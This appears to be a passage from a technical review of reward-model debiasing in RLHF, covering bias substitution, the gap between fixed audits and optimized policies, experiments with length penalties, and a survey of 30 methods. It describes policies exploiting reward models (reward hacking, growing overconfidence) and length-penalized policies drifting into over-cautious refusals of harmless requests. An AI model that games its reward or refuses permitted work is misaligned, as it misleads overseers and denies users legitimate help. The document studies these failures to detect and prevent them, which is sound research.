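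The search can also miss biases. It avoids attributes that would require major changes to a response, and it can't find a bias that the judge shares. In the study by Bharadwaj and colleagues, language models used as judges preferred the flattering response roughly 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. With one of those judges, the search would discard flattery as a candidate. Wang and colleagues used a newer judge, which may be better. They also removed by hand any candidates that people would not find undesirable, but this can't recover biases that the search missed.

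*BiasScope* (2026) applies the automated search to the judges themselves. It found biases in models of different families and sizes, and even strong models often made errors on the harder benchmark built from its results. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith, 2026) looks for unnamed cues in existing preference data instead of generating new responses. It compares the choices of three language models with those of human annotators on more than 27,000 pairs of responses. The most interpretable results came from sparse autoencoders, networks that describe each text as a combination of a few features, which a person can then try to name. This approach finds associations, so a verifier would still need to test rewritten responses to show that a feature changes a score.

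Developers can also train against the cues that a search finds. *RewardExplainer* (2026) identified six possible biases from 50 pairs of responses and used them to build fine-tuning data, which made the reward models more robust to superficial cues. Developers who do this should keep some of the cues out of training to use as an independent test.

### How well accuracy predicts the trained policy

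Developers run these tests to predict what a policy will do. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) measured how well accuracy on RewardBench predicts this. They trained ten reward models on the same data with different shares of the labels flipped at random. They then treated each model in turn as the true reward and the other nine as imperfect substitutes, which gave 90 pairs.

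For every combination, they optimized a policy against the substitute and measured its policy regret, or how far it fell short of a policy optimized against the true reward. They expressed this as the share of the possible gain that the policy achieved, so a positive correlation means that more accurate reward models led to better policies. The rank correlation between accuracy and this share was 0.75 under best-of-N selection and 0.61 under PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. The ordinary correlations were 0.75 and 0.64, so accuracy accounted for about 57% of the variation under best-of-N and 41% under PPO.

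Reward models with similar accuracy sometimes led to very different policies. This makes it hard to judge debiasing by accuracy, because the original and debiased models often have nearly the same accuracy, as in the experiments by Fein and colleagues. The correlation comes from models whose accuracy differed because of flipped labels, so it is little help in predicting which of two equally accurate models will produce the better policy.

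Randomly flipped labels also differ from a spurious cue because they favor no particular kind of response, whereas a bias toward length pushes every policy toward longer responses. The correlations could therefore be lower for reward models with strong biases. PPO also ran without a KL penalty, so the policies could drift further from the reference policy than usual.

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) points out that benchmark accuracy can mislead when the benchmark's prompts or responses differ from those the reward model scores during training. Wen and colleagues tried filling the test set with responses from the policy's starting model. The rank correlation fell from 0.75 to 0.64 under best-of-N selection and rose only from 0.61 to 0.65 under PPO. Using five responses per prompt instead of two helped slightly in both cases.

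A fixed set of responses from the starting model doesn't include what the policy writes after optimization. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed only on a fixed audit set can distinguish successful debiasing from bias substitution or overcorrection.

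## Why optimization can exploit what a fixed test misses

Optimization shifts the policy-induced distribution toward responses with high rewards, while the audit set stays fixed. If a debiased reward model still overrates some kind of response, that kind may be rare in the audit set but make up nearly all of what the optimized policy writes. Lamparth and colleagues call this the measurement-versus-optimization gap: developers measure the reward on one distribution of responses, and the policy optimizes it on another.

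### Optimizing against a fixed reward model

Researchers first measured a simpler version of the problem, with unedited reward models. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied how far a policy can optimize an imperfect reward before true quality suffers. Because human judgments were too expensive, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They labeled 100,000 pairs of responses using this model's score, called the gold reward, then trained smaller reward models on most of these labels and optimized policies against the smaller models.

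The gold reward rose at first and then fell, even as the policies kept earning more from the smaller models. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized policy and the starting one. For best-of-N selection, the gold reward followed

R(d) = d(a − b·d),

where a and b depend on the smaller reward model. This curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and is back at zero at twice that distance. Reinforcement learning followed a similar formula, with log d in place of the second d. A KL penalty did not help in these experiments. It made training settle closer to the starting policy, but the gold reward at any given distance was the same as without it, so the penalty worked like stopping early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

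Random error alone would not explain the fall. They show that if a reward model's score is the gold reward plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed, the expected gold reward always increases with the score, though more slowly than the score does. The fall therefore requires another kind of error, and a systematic preference for a spurious cue is one candidate.

More training data helps, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive that the achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as

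√min(log M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model and K is the KL divergence the policy may spend. This formula fitted their experiments closely, with a 70-billion-parameter model supplying the gold reward. Once K exceeds about log M, more optimization brings no further gain. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log M, so it raises the ceiling by only about 41%.

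These studies take the reward model as given. Debiasing changes the reward model, so a developer also needs to know how a policy optimized against the debiased model differs from one optimized against the original.

### The possible outcomes of removing a cue

Lamparth and colleagues describe each response by a fixed list of features f₁, …, f_K, such as length, confidence and agreement with the user. A reward's linear reliance on these features is the set of coefficients g₁, …, g_K for which g₁f₁ + … + g_K f_K best fits the reward r on the audit set, measured by squared error. In matrix form, with f as the column of features and the averages taken over the audit set,

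g = (E[f fᵀ])⁻¹ E[f r].

To remove feature i by projection, the developer subtracts its fitted term from the reward. The new reward, r′ = r − gᵢfᵢ, has zero measured reliance on that feature.

The outcome depends on two policies, π optimized against r and π′ optimized against r′, with the same reference policy and the same β. For every spurious cue j other than the targeted one, the shift is

Δⱼ = E_π′[fⱼ] − E_π[fⱼ],

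and the change in true quality is

ΔJ = E_π′[R] − E_π[R],

where R is the true reward.

| True quality | No other spurious cue shifts | Another spurious cue shifts |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Success | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same | No effect | Neutral substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

Contaminated success is the easiest failure to miss, because the policy really has improved. The improvement simply hides a shift on another cue.

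Overcorrection can happen in two ways. The developer may subtract too much, in which case subtracting less would work better. Or the cue may carry useful information, as length does when it reflects thoroughness, and then subtracting less only reduces the damage.

The classification counts any shift on a spurious cue, in either direction. A policy that becomes better and less overconfident would therefore count as a contaminated success. That seems too harsh, so a verifier should report the direction of each shift. The classification can also be lenient, because it can exclude shifts on cues that are only partly spurious, such as length. If a developer penalizes flattery and the policy starts padding its answers, the padding may not count as substitution.

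### A worked example

Lamparth and colleagues use a model in which all features follow a normal distribution, so that the optimal policy has a simple formula. The numbers below are illustrative.

Suppose the features are length, confidence and quality, each measured in standard deviations from the reference policy's average. Longer responses tend to hedge, so length and confidence have a correlation of −0.4. Longer responses are also slightly better, with a correlation of 0.2 between length and quality. Confidence and quality are uncorrelated. The reward model computes

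r = length + 0.5 · confidence + quality,

while the true reward is quality alone, and β is 1.

The optimal policy multiplies the probability of each response by exp(r/β). When the features are normal and the reward is a weighted sum of them, this leaves their spread and correlations unchanged and moves only their averages. The new averages are

mean = Σw / β,

where Σ is the matrix of correlations and w is the list of reward weights. Each feature's average is therefore a sum of contributions, one from each term of the reward. The contribution is the term's weight times its correlation with the feature.

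| Policy's average | From the length term | From the confidence term | From the quality term | Total | Total without the length term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 1.0 | −0.2 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Confidence | −0.4 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Quality | 0.2 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.0 |

Debiasing deletes the length term. The policy's average length drops from 1.0 to 0, the same as the reference policy's, so the length bias seems to be gone. But average confidence rises from 0.1 to 0.5 and quality falls from 1.2 to 1.0, which makes this a harmful substitution.

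Removing the length reward leaves the reward's weight on confidence at 0.5. Confidence still rises, because the length reward had been holding it down. The policy wrote longer answers to earn that reward, and longer answers hedge more. Lamparth and colleagues describe substitution as redirected optimization pressure, but in this example the pressure toward confidence stays the same and the length reward stops counteracting it. Alavi explained the new errors of debiased image classifiers in much the same way.

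The policy's quality falls because the reference policy's longer responses tend to be better. Rewarding length had therefore selected slightly better answers, even though length itself adds nothing to the true reward.

A developer who audited the new reward on responses from the reference policy would probably approve it. The reward's correlation with length is exactly zero, and its correlation with quality has risen from 0.80 to 0.89. It would rank about 85% of random pairs correctly, compared with 80% for the old reward. The one warning would be its correlation with confidence, which has risen from 0.07 to 0.45, but the developer would see this only by checking a cue that the edit did not target.

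### Why the scale of the reward matters

It may seem odd that a more accurate reward leads to a worse policy. The reason is that deleting the length term also made the rewards less spread out. Among the reference policy's responses, their standard deviation falls from 1.5 to 1.12. With β unchanged, smaller differences in reward move the policy less. In this model,

average quality = (correlation of reward with quality) × (standard deviation of reward) / β,

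which gives 0.80 × 1.5 = 1.2 before debiasing and 0.89 × 1.12 = 1.0 after.

If the developer multiplies the debiased reward by 1.34 to restore the original standard deviation, the ranking of responses stays the same, but the policy's averages all grow by that factor. Quality becomes 1.34, higher than the original 1.2, and confidence becomes 0.67, so the same removal is now a contaminated success instead of a harmful substitution. The comparison is also fairer, because the rescaled reward moves the policy exactly as far from the reference policy as the original reward did, with a KL divergence of 1.125, compared with 0.625 without rescaling.

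In the example, quality therefore falls because optimization is weaker, while the removal itself raises confidence, and rescaling raises it further. To separate the two effects, Lamparth and colleagues define a version of the removal that preserves the reward scale on the audit set.

Removing a cue can also increase the reward's scale. In another of their examples, length is negatively correlated with the other two features, so the length term partly cancels the rest of the reward. Removing the length term raises the average squared reward from 1.25 to 2.

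Ranking accuracy and win rates can't detect any of this, because they depend only on the order of the rewards. A debiasing method that halved every reward would leave a reward model's accuracy on RewardBench unchanged, but it would affect the policy in the same way as doubling β. Training code can change the scale again, since many implementations divide each batch of rewards by its standard deviation.

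The example also shows how substitution differs from the overoptimization that Gao and colleagues measured, in which quality peaks and then declines. Here, lowering β always raises the policy's average quality under either reward, but substitution occurs even with mild optimization.

### Why no audit score can separate the outcomes

The first theorem of Lamparth and colleagues concerns every score B that a verifier could compute from the audit set. B may use the old reward r, the new reward r′, all the listed features and even the true reward R of each audited response. This covers ranking accuracy, correlation with length, reliance on every listed cue, and any combination of them. The theorem states that there are four situations with the same r, r′, R, features, audit set and β in which

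B₁ = B₂ = B₃ = B₄ for every such score B,

but the outcomes are success, contaminated success, harmful substitution and overcorrection.

The proof varies only the reference policy. The true reward is quality, the old reward is length + confidence + quality, and the new reward is confidence + quality. The three features are independent on the audit set, but in the reference policies' responses, length is correlated with the other two to different degrees. By the formula from the worked example, deleting the length term changes the average of each remaining feature by −1/β times that feature's correlation with length. The table uses β = 1. In the third row, the proof allows any correlation between length and quality strictly between 0 and 0.5.

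| Correlation of length and confidence | Correlation of length and quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | Contaminated success |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | −0.5 | −0.2 | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

Each audit score is the same in all four rows because its inputs do not change. A larger audit set or more measurements would not help, because the audit would still lack information about how the features vary together in the policy's initial responses. The same construction produces no effect if both correlations are zero.

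Confidence falls in the second and third rows. This counts as a shift under the classification, although most people would not say a less confident policy exploits confidence. This doesn't weaken the theorem, because changing the correlation between length and confidence from 0.5 to −0.5 makes confidence rise by 0.5 and leaves the rest of the table unchanged.

The second theorem is that a verifier can identify the outcome if it also measures the two optimized policies. The outcomes are defined by Δⱼ and ΔJ, which are both differences between averages over the policies' responses, so a verifier with those averages can read the outcome from the table of outcomes. The theorem is useful in practice because it specifies what to measure, namely true quality and every other listed cue under both policies.

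### How the audit set shapes the removal

The audit set also determines the coefficient gᵢ that the developer subtracts. If the reward is a weighted sum of the listed features, as in the worked example, the fit recovers the true weights from any sufficiently varied audit set. Real reward models are more complex, so the fitted coefficient can change with the audit set.

Lamparth and colleagues show the effect by adding the square of length to the reward, so that it contains length + length². This part of the reward is lowest half a standard deviation below average length and rises in both directions from there. On an audit set with average length 0, the fitted coefficient on length is 1.0, and subtracting the fitted term leads to harmful substitution. With the same reward model and reference policy but an audit set of short responses (average length −1.5), rewards mostly fall as length increases,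 so the coefficient is −1.4. Subtracting the fitted term then adds a bonus for length, and the outcome becomes a contaminated success.

Differences between prompts can cause a similar error. Suppose responses to easy prompts run to about 100 words and score 3, while responses to hard prompts run to about 300 words and score 1. Among responses to the same prompt, length makes no difference to the reward. A line fitted to all the responses falls by 1 point per 100 words, so the developer adds 1 point per 100 words to every reward. All the responses now score about 4, and the correlation between length and reward is gone. But the policy chooses among responses to a single prompt, and there the correction gives longer responses a higher reward. Fitting only the differences between responses to the same prompt avoids this error.

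### What the theorems leave open

The first theorem is an existence result. It shows that audit scores can't guarantee success, but not that they are usually wrong. Its four reference policies were chosen to produce four different outcomes, and real policies trained on similar data may resemble one another much more.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) provides independent evidence that the starting policy matters in practice. When 113 reward models were used for best-of-16 selection, benchmark score had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of the selected answers. The study then used 17 reward models to train a single starting policy with reinforcement learning. Reward models built from the same model family as the policy gave similarly good results across benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5. Those built from a different starting point often failed to improve the policy,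 even when they were among the best on the benchmark. This is not a direct test of the theorem, because the study changed the reward model and kept the starting policy fixed. It also measured task performance and did not track spurious cues.

Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, reach a related conclusion by analyzing how training moves probability between responses. If the starting policy almost never writes a response, a wrong reward for that response has a negligible effect on a training run of limited length. Rewarding a mediocre response too little can even help if the policy writes it often, because training might otherwise stall at that response. The same error can therefore be harmful with one starting policy and harmless with another. The proofs cover a simplified policy and a single prompt. In experiments with language models, accuracy measures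 that accounted for the policy usually predicted training results better than ordinary accuracy did, but the correlation was sometimes still weak.

The first theorem also depends on the audit set differing from the reference policy's responses, as it does for standard benchmarks. If the audited responses come from the reference policy and the developer knows β, weighting each one by exp(r/β) estimates what the optimized policy would write. This works only when optimization is mild. With the original reward in the worked example and β at 1, 10,000 weighted responses give about as much information as 1,050 sampled directly from the optimized policy. With β at 0.5, they give about as much as one, because nearly all the weight falls on a few extreme responses.

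The second theorem has demanding requirements too. Someone has to list the cues in advance, so a verifier who tracks length, confidence and flattery can rule out substitution only among those three. The classification also compares averages. If half of a policy's answers became overconfident and the other half excessively cautious, average confidence might not change.

The verifier also needs a measure of true quality, which the reward model was supposed to provide. Known answers can provide it for factual questions, but for open-ended ones the usual judge is another language model. If that judge is also biased toward confident answers, it may rate a harmful substitution as an improvement.

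Measured averages are never exactly equal, so Lamparth and colleagues count a shift only if it exceeds a margin based on its standard error. With a small sample, the margin is wide and the test can miss a real shift. Testing many cues makes false alarms more likely. If a verifier tests ten unrelated cues at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 40%. Lamparth and colleagues would rather accept the extra false alarms than miss a substitution.

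Neither theorem shows how often debiasing fails, so Lamparth and colleagues also trained policies against a length-penalized reward and surveyed 30 published works on debiasing.

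## What happens when policies are optimized against debiased rewards

Few experiments have measured how policies behave when trained on debiased rewards. In those that have, length corrections improved some policies and made others worse, and the usual test of the reward model on a fixed set of responses did not predict which. Almost none tracked enough cues to show whether another cue had replaced length.

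### Two length corrections under best-of-64 selection

Lamparth and colleagues tested two published corrections with best-of-64 selection. Huang and colleagues' calibration subtracts from each response's reward the amount that responses of its length usually get. Fein and colleagues' projection deletes a length direction from the reward model's last hidden state.

The test used the same five reward models that Fein and colleagues studied. A small language model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, wrote 64 responses to each prompt. The test prompts were 512 general requests from AlpacaEval and 807 grade-school math problems from GSM8K. The researchers fitted both corrections on other prompts.

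Fein, Lamparth and Kochenderfer co-wrote both papers, which report the same experiment, so it is a single piece of evidence. It compares their own method with a competitor. They ran the calibration at its default strength, although Huang and colleagues made the strength adjustable and found that a stronger setting worked best on RewardBench.

On the AlpacaEval prompts, the calibration reduced the pooled correlation between length and reward, as intended. This correlation, calculated over all responses to all prompts together, fell from 0.316 to 0.037 (both figures are mean absolute values over the five models). But best-of-64 selection only compares responses to the same prompt, so the relevant measure is the within-prompt correlation, calculated among the 64 responses to each prompt and then averaged over prompts. The calibration raised this from 0.103 to 0.116.

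### How one correlation can vanish while the other grows

The following made-up example has two prompts, one asking for a fact and one for an explanation, with three responses to each.

| Prompt | Words | Reward | Reward after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact | 100 | 2 | 0 |
| Fact | 200 | 1 | −3 |
| Fact | 300 | 3 | −3 |
| Explanation | 300 | 8 | 2 |
| Explanation | 400 | 7 | −1 |
| Explanation | 500 | 9 | −1 |

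A straight line fitted to all six responses rises by 2 points per 100 words, so the developer subtracts 2 points per 100 words from every reward. The pooled correlation between length and reward falls from 0.83 to exactly zero, but the correlation within each prompt goes from 0.50 to −0.87. Best-of-3 selection, which used to pick the longest response to each prompt, now picks the shortest.

As in the earlier example of easy and hard prompts, most of the slope comes from the difference between the prompts, because explanations are longer and happen to get rewards about 6 points higher. Among responses to the same prompt, the reward rises by only half a point per 100 words.

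The 6-point difference is arbitrary because the usual training loss compares only responses to the same prompt. Adding 6 points to the reward of every response to a prompt changes neither best-of-N selection nor the optimal policy under reinforcement learning, but does change the pooled correlation.

### What the corrections did to the selected responses

The next table gives the within-prompt correlations on AlpacaEval. The win rates are length-controlled and compare the responses selected after each correction with those the original reward model selected, so 50% means no change.

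| Reward model | Correlation, original | Calibrated | Projected | Win rate, calibrated | Win rate, projected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.168 | 0.048 | 0.005 | 50.4% | 54.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | −0.061 | −0.099 | −0.011 | 48.7% | 46.2% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.134 | −0.065 | 0.087 | 50.1% | 51.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.065 | −0.138 | 0.032 | 48.2% | 51.7% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.088 | −0.228 | 0.041 | 51.2% | 51.8% |

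After calibration, all four newer reward models favored shorter responses, and three of them had a stronger correlation with length than before. Projection brought the correlation closer to zero for all five models and improved the win rate for four. For AllenAI-Llama-8B, projection did worse than calibration, and both did significantly worse than no correction.

Projection helped the four models that had favored longer responses, most of all DeBERTa, where the correlation was strongest. It hurt the one model that had slightly favored shorter responses. Five models are too few to establish a pattern, but it would make sense for a correction to help only models biased in the direction it was meant to fix.

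The within-prompt correlation is still a poor guide to quality. AllenAI-Llama-8B had a correlation of almost zero after projection but the lowest win rate in the table, while Skywork-Qwen-0.6B's win rate improved after calibration even though it had the strongest correlation. Most of the win rates are within two points of 50%. Length control is also imperfect, and Lamparth and colleagues cite a test in which one model's length-controlled win rate ranged from 23% to 29% when only the requested length changed.

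The math problems have known answers, so measuring accuracy does not require a judge. Calibration again increased the average size of the within-prompt correlation, from 0.076 to 0.096, but this time every model ended up favoring longer responses. This is probably because harder problems get longer solutions and lower rewards, so calibration gives long solutions a bonus. Projection reduced the average to 0.007.

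Calibration lowered average math accuracy from 62.1% to 61.2%, mainly because AllenAI-Llama-8B dropped from 71.5% to 67.9%. Projection instead raised the average to 62.8%, but only because DeBERTa rose from 32.8% to 36.4%. The other four models changed by at most 0.2 points under projection.

Nobody measured confidence, flattery or any other cue in the selected responses, so the losses could come from overcorrection or bias substitution, as Lamparth and colleagues acknowledge.

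### A length penalty during reinforcement learning

Best-of-64 selection can only choose among responses that the starting policy already writes. To see what happens when the policy itself changes, Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct against Skywork-Llama-8B. They used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that samples several responses to each prompt, here four, and reinforces those with above-average rewards. The reward was

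r(x, y) − λ · (number of tokens in y) / 100,

with λ set to 0, 4 or 8. They trained four policies at each setting, with different random seeds, for 600 steps each.

The researchers then tested the policies on questions outside the training data. On TriviaQA, the policy gave a short answer in its own words and stated the probability that the answer was right. MMLU is multiple-choice. In the flattery test, a user questioned the policy's answer, and the researchers counted how often the policy replaced a correct answer with a wrong one. The ranges in the table are 95% intervals.

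| Measure | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response length (tokens) | 192 | 204 (194–212) | 188 (181–195) | 170 (161–179) |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 (0.53–0.58) | 0.52 (0.47–0.57) | 0.41 (0.29–0.52) |
| Stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 (0.78–0.82) | 0.82 (0.80–0.83) | 0.84 (0.82–0.85) |
| AUROC of confidence | 0.71 | 0.72 (0.71–0.74) | 0.71 (0.67–0.74) | 0.65 (0.62–0.69) |
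| MMLU accuracy | 0.60 | 0.61 (0.59–0.62) | 0.61 (0.59–0.63) | 0.62 (0.60–0.63) |
| Correct answers abandoned | 0.65 | 0.58 (0.52–0.64) | 0.65 (0.59–0.70) | 0.60 (0.54–0.66) |

The strongest penalty made answers shorter, as intended, but it also made the policies less accurate on TriviaQA and more confident. The probability that a correct answer comes with higher confidence than an incorrect one (the AUROC) fell from 0.72 to 0.65. Rescaling the stated probabilities could not fix this, because the AUROC depends only on their order. Policies trained without the penalty stayed close to the starting model on accuracy, confidence and AUROC, so the penalty caused the changes. MMLU accuracy and the flattery measure did not change significantly.

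Lamparth and colleagues classify this result as harmful substitution. They argue that hedging takes extra words and that reward models already tend to penalize it, so a length penalty pushes the policy further toward sounding certain. The fall in accuracy is well supported, but their explanation is less certain.

Overconfidence, measured as average confidence minus accuracy, grew from 0.24 to 0.43, and lower accuracy accounts for 0.15 of that 0.19 increase. The researchers did not test whether the reward depended more on confidence when scoring the trained policies' responses. They suggest testing this by regressing reward on confidence among responses to the same prompt, holding length fixed. They also did not count refusals, which the grading would treat as wrong answers.

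The penalty may also have been too strong. Training without it lengthened the answers by only 12 tokens, so there was little length bias to remove. With λ at 8, the answers became 22 tokens shorter than before training. In the tests by Wang and colleagues, false details raised this reward model's score by an average of 2.52 points, and with λ at 8 the policy could gain as much reward by cutting about 32 tokens. With λ at 4, the answers stayed close to their original length, and the changes in confidence and accuracy were of borderline statistical significance. Four runs may be too few to detect a moderate effect, since the interval for accuracy at that setting includes a fall of nine points.

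The experiment covers one small policy, one reward model and one set of training prompts. The interval for TriviaQA accuracy at the highest setting is wide, which suggests that the four runs differed considerably. The result shows that bias substitution is a realistic risk when the correction is a fixed penalty added to the finished score, as it was here, but it provides little evidence about editing a reward model's activations or retraining it.

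### Would shorter answers be more flattering?

The flattery test in that experiment measures only whether a policy gives in when a user objects. Lamparth and colleagues also studied a different kind of flattery in 14,375 responses from eight language models to posts on a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. They kept only posts where other users had judged the poster to be at fault, and a language model labeled whether each response endorsed what the poster had done.

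Responses that endorsed the post's author were 124.5 characters shorter on average (95% interval 108.9 to 140.0), after adjusting for the post and the model. The models had also given a separate one-word verdict on each post. Siding with the author in that verdict had no reliable association with the length of the full response (a difference of 15.0 characters, with an interval that included zero). The two labels agreed on only 72.1% of responses, so the association between flattery and length depends on how a researcher defines flattery.

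A length penalty could therefore make a policy more likely to endorse users' bad behavior, if nothing else about its answers changed. But this prediction rests on a correlation in existing responses, and nobody applied a penalty to test it. Lamparth and colleagues report evidence of the opposite relationship from Beigi and colleagues (2026), who found that a policy optimized to exploit either flattery or verbosity also did more of the other. In that case, penalizing length might reduce flattery.

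### What length penalties leave behind

In *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF*, Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained policies with a length penalty as a baseline for their own method, EPPO. The length-penalized policies still got worse late in training, as judged by GPT-4, and Miao and colleagues identified the remaining problem as over-cautious refusals. EPPO instead penalizes changes in how much the total size of the activations drops across the policy's final layer, because the researchers found that unusually large drops accompany exploitation of the reward model.

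They gave examples of the refusals but did not compare the refusal rate with that of a policy trained without the penalty, so the penalty may have increased refusals or just failed to prevent them. An increase is plausible because refusals are usually short, so a length penalty reduces their reward only slightly.

The penalty still seems to have helped. In tests with Llama3-8B, EPPO beat ordinary reinforcement learning in 66% to 78% of comparisons, depending on the test set, and beat the length-penalized version in 46% to 69%. The penalized policy lost to EPPO less often than the ordinary one did on all four test sets. This comparison is indirect, but it suggests that the penalized policy improved overall while still exploiting the reward model in another way.

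The targeted cue can also survive. Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, added a length penalty to DPO. DPO's implicit reward is based on the log of the ratio between the policy's probability for a response and the reference policy's. With ordinary DPO, this reward correlated only weakly with length on the preference data but substantially on the trained policy's own responses, so a check on the preference data alone would have missed most of the correlation. Lamparth and colleagues report that even with the penalty, length still accounted for 19% to 37% of the variation in the implicit reward on the policy's responses in 11 of 12 settings.

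### Debiasing that held up under training

*Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* provides the best evidence that debiasing can work. Its method, FiMi-RM, retrains a reward model to remove a fitted length curve. Besides the main tests with Qwen2.5-7B, the study reports five more comparisons between policies optimized against the ordinary reward model and policies optimized against the retrained one. SimPO is a variant of DPO that needs no reference policy.

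| Optimization | Win rate, ordinary | Win rate, retrained | Characters, ordinary | Characters, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, Qwen2.5-7B | 58.8% | 67.4% | 1,285 | 999 |
| SimPO, Qwen2.5-7B | 53.7% | 55.0% | 711 | 549 |
| DPO, Gemma2-9B | 57.4% | 59.5% | 1,135 | 773 |
| Best-of-8, Gemma2-9B | 62.9% | 66.7% | 756 | 534 |
| Best-of-8, Qwen2.5-7B, broader preference data | 62.0% | 66.6% | 1,627 | 1,595 |

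These win rates are length-controlled and measured against the starting model. Win rates without length control also rose in all five comparisons. That is reassuring because judges tend to favor longer answers, and the retrained reward models led to shorter ones.

The GRPO result is the most relevant because Lamparth and colleagues used the same algorithm and got a less accurate policy. The two experiments differ in many ways, including the policy, the reward model and the kind of correction. The difference in how much bias there was to remove could matter. The ordinary reward model in the FiMi-RM study clearly favored length, while Skywork-Llama-8B had hardly lengthened its policy's answers.

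The measures of quality also differ. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* reports judged win rates for GRPO but does not test factual accuracy or track confidence or flattery. A judge that favors confident answers could have missed a shift like the one on TriviaQA. The study also does not report variation between training runs. The method's success depends partly on how the length curve is fitted. When the researchers used a polynomial instead of a small network, the best-of-8 win rate fell to 67.1%, below that of the ordinary reward model.

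In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model on examples that a language model had altered to separate real quality from spurious cues. According to Lamparth and colleagues, three rounds of DPO against it gave a length-controlled win rate of 59.9%, compared with 52.4% for the ordinary reward model. This study also found a possible side effect under best-of-N selection: for every N, refusals of harmless requests were 0.1 to 0.7 percentage points more common than with the ordinary reward model.

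### A survey of 30 methods

Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 studies that propose or test ways to reduce bias in preference learning, to see how many could detect bias substitution. They checked whether each study tested the optimized policy for changes in true quality and in spurious cues other than the targeted one.

| Evidence | Studies |
|---|---|
| Quality fell in at least one setting | 5 |
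| Quality rose, but the study did not track a stated list of other cues | 12 |
| No measurement that isolates the effect on the policy's quality | 13 |

None of the 30 studies reported enough to establish a clean success, though this does not mean that the methods failed. When a study reports better answers, its method may have removed the bias cleanly, or a shift in another cue may have gone unnoticed. If the measure of quality was too narrow, the policy could even have become worse without the study detecting it, as the unchanged MMLU scores in the GRPO experiment illustrate.

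The five studies with a fall in quality do not prove substitution either, since they did not track the other cues. Two of them, by Huang and colleagues and by Fein and colleagues, are in this group only because of the best-of-64 test. The settings in Huang and colleagues' own report were all favorable. In the study by Bu and colleagues, the fall in quality came from the rebalanced data they used as a baseline. GPT-4o preferred the resulting policy in 25% of comparisons and the standard one in 45%.

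In Singhal and colleagues' experiment on RLCD, rebalancing barely reduced the reward model's heavy reliance on length, yet the new policy won just 44% of comparisons with the standard one. On the technical questions in Stack, the rebalanced policy won 57%. In the fifth study, by Park and colleagues, the length penalty lowered the win rate on summaries from about 56% to 45% at one setting. They describe this drop as not statistically significant, while Lamparth and colleagues estimate that it is significant. Each setting had only one training run.

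Some of the classifications are debatable. Lamparth and colleagues place DIR among the 13 undetermined methods because its results do not separate bias reduction from better task performance. But the policy Li and colleagues trained against their debiased reward model scored higher on average than the one they trained against an ordinary reward model. This is evidence that quality improved, though it doesn't show what happened to other cues.

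A few studies tracked one or two additional features, usually length or refusals. Shinoda and colleagues, whose work is not in the survey, tracked five, but all were surface features. None of the 30 surveyed studies measured confidence in the optimized policy's answers, the cue that rose in the GRPO experiment.

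## A procedure for verifying that a cue is gone

None of the 30 surveyed studies reported enough to establish a clean success, so developers have no complete example to copy. However, Lamparth and colleagues give detailed advice on what to measure. Their advice and the earlier experiments suggest eight checks, which a verifier can run roughly from least to most demanding. Each check has a result that stops the process, so the verifier doesn't run the most demanding checks on a reward model with an obvious fault. The suggested sample sizes are rough minimums.

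### Before any testing

The verifier first writes down which of the four claims the developer is making (about encoding, use, the audit set or optimized policies), which prompts and starting policies the claim covers, and how large a change would count as failure, such as a loss of three points of accuracy. If the developer claims only a zero correlation on the audit set, and fitted the correction to that set, the verifier can stop here because there is nothing to test.

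The written claim should also list other cues to watch. Lamparth and colleagues want developers to track at least length, confidence and flattery. The list in *BiasReducer* (2026), which presents a method for reducing bias in reward models, also includes verbosity, formatting, emoji and exclamation marks, and hedging. The claim should list refusals too, because they remained a problem in Miao and colleagues' length-penalized policies. A search can add cues specific to one reward model, such as the redundant elaboration, prestigious-sounding language and uncertainty expressed in numbers that *RewardExplainer* found. Such a search uses fixed responses, so the verifier still has to measure each candidate cue in the optimized policy's responses.

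The second check uses tests that the developer of the fix has not seen. The verifier withholds a set of prompts, a rewriting model, some types of probe and a few of the listed cues. Once the developer has used a test to revise the fix, that test is no longer independent. The verifier must replace it before continuing, and so needs enough material for several rounds.

A verifier also needs to know whether the tests can detect a cue. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a training testbed in which a language model grades responses against a rubric, or list of criteria. The researchers plant known biases in this judge and study how they lead to reward hacking. A verifier can similarly add a small bonus for a harmless phrase to the scores from a copy of the reward model. If the tests on altered responses and optimized policies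 miss the planted phrase, passing them is only weak evidence that the original cue is gone.

### Testing the reward model

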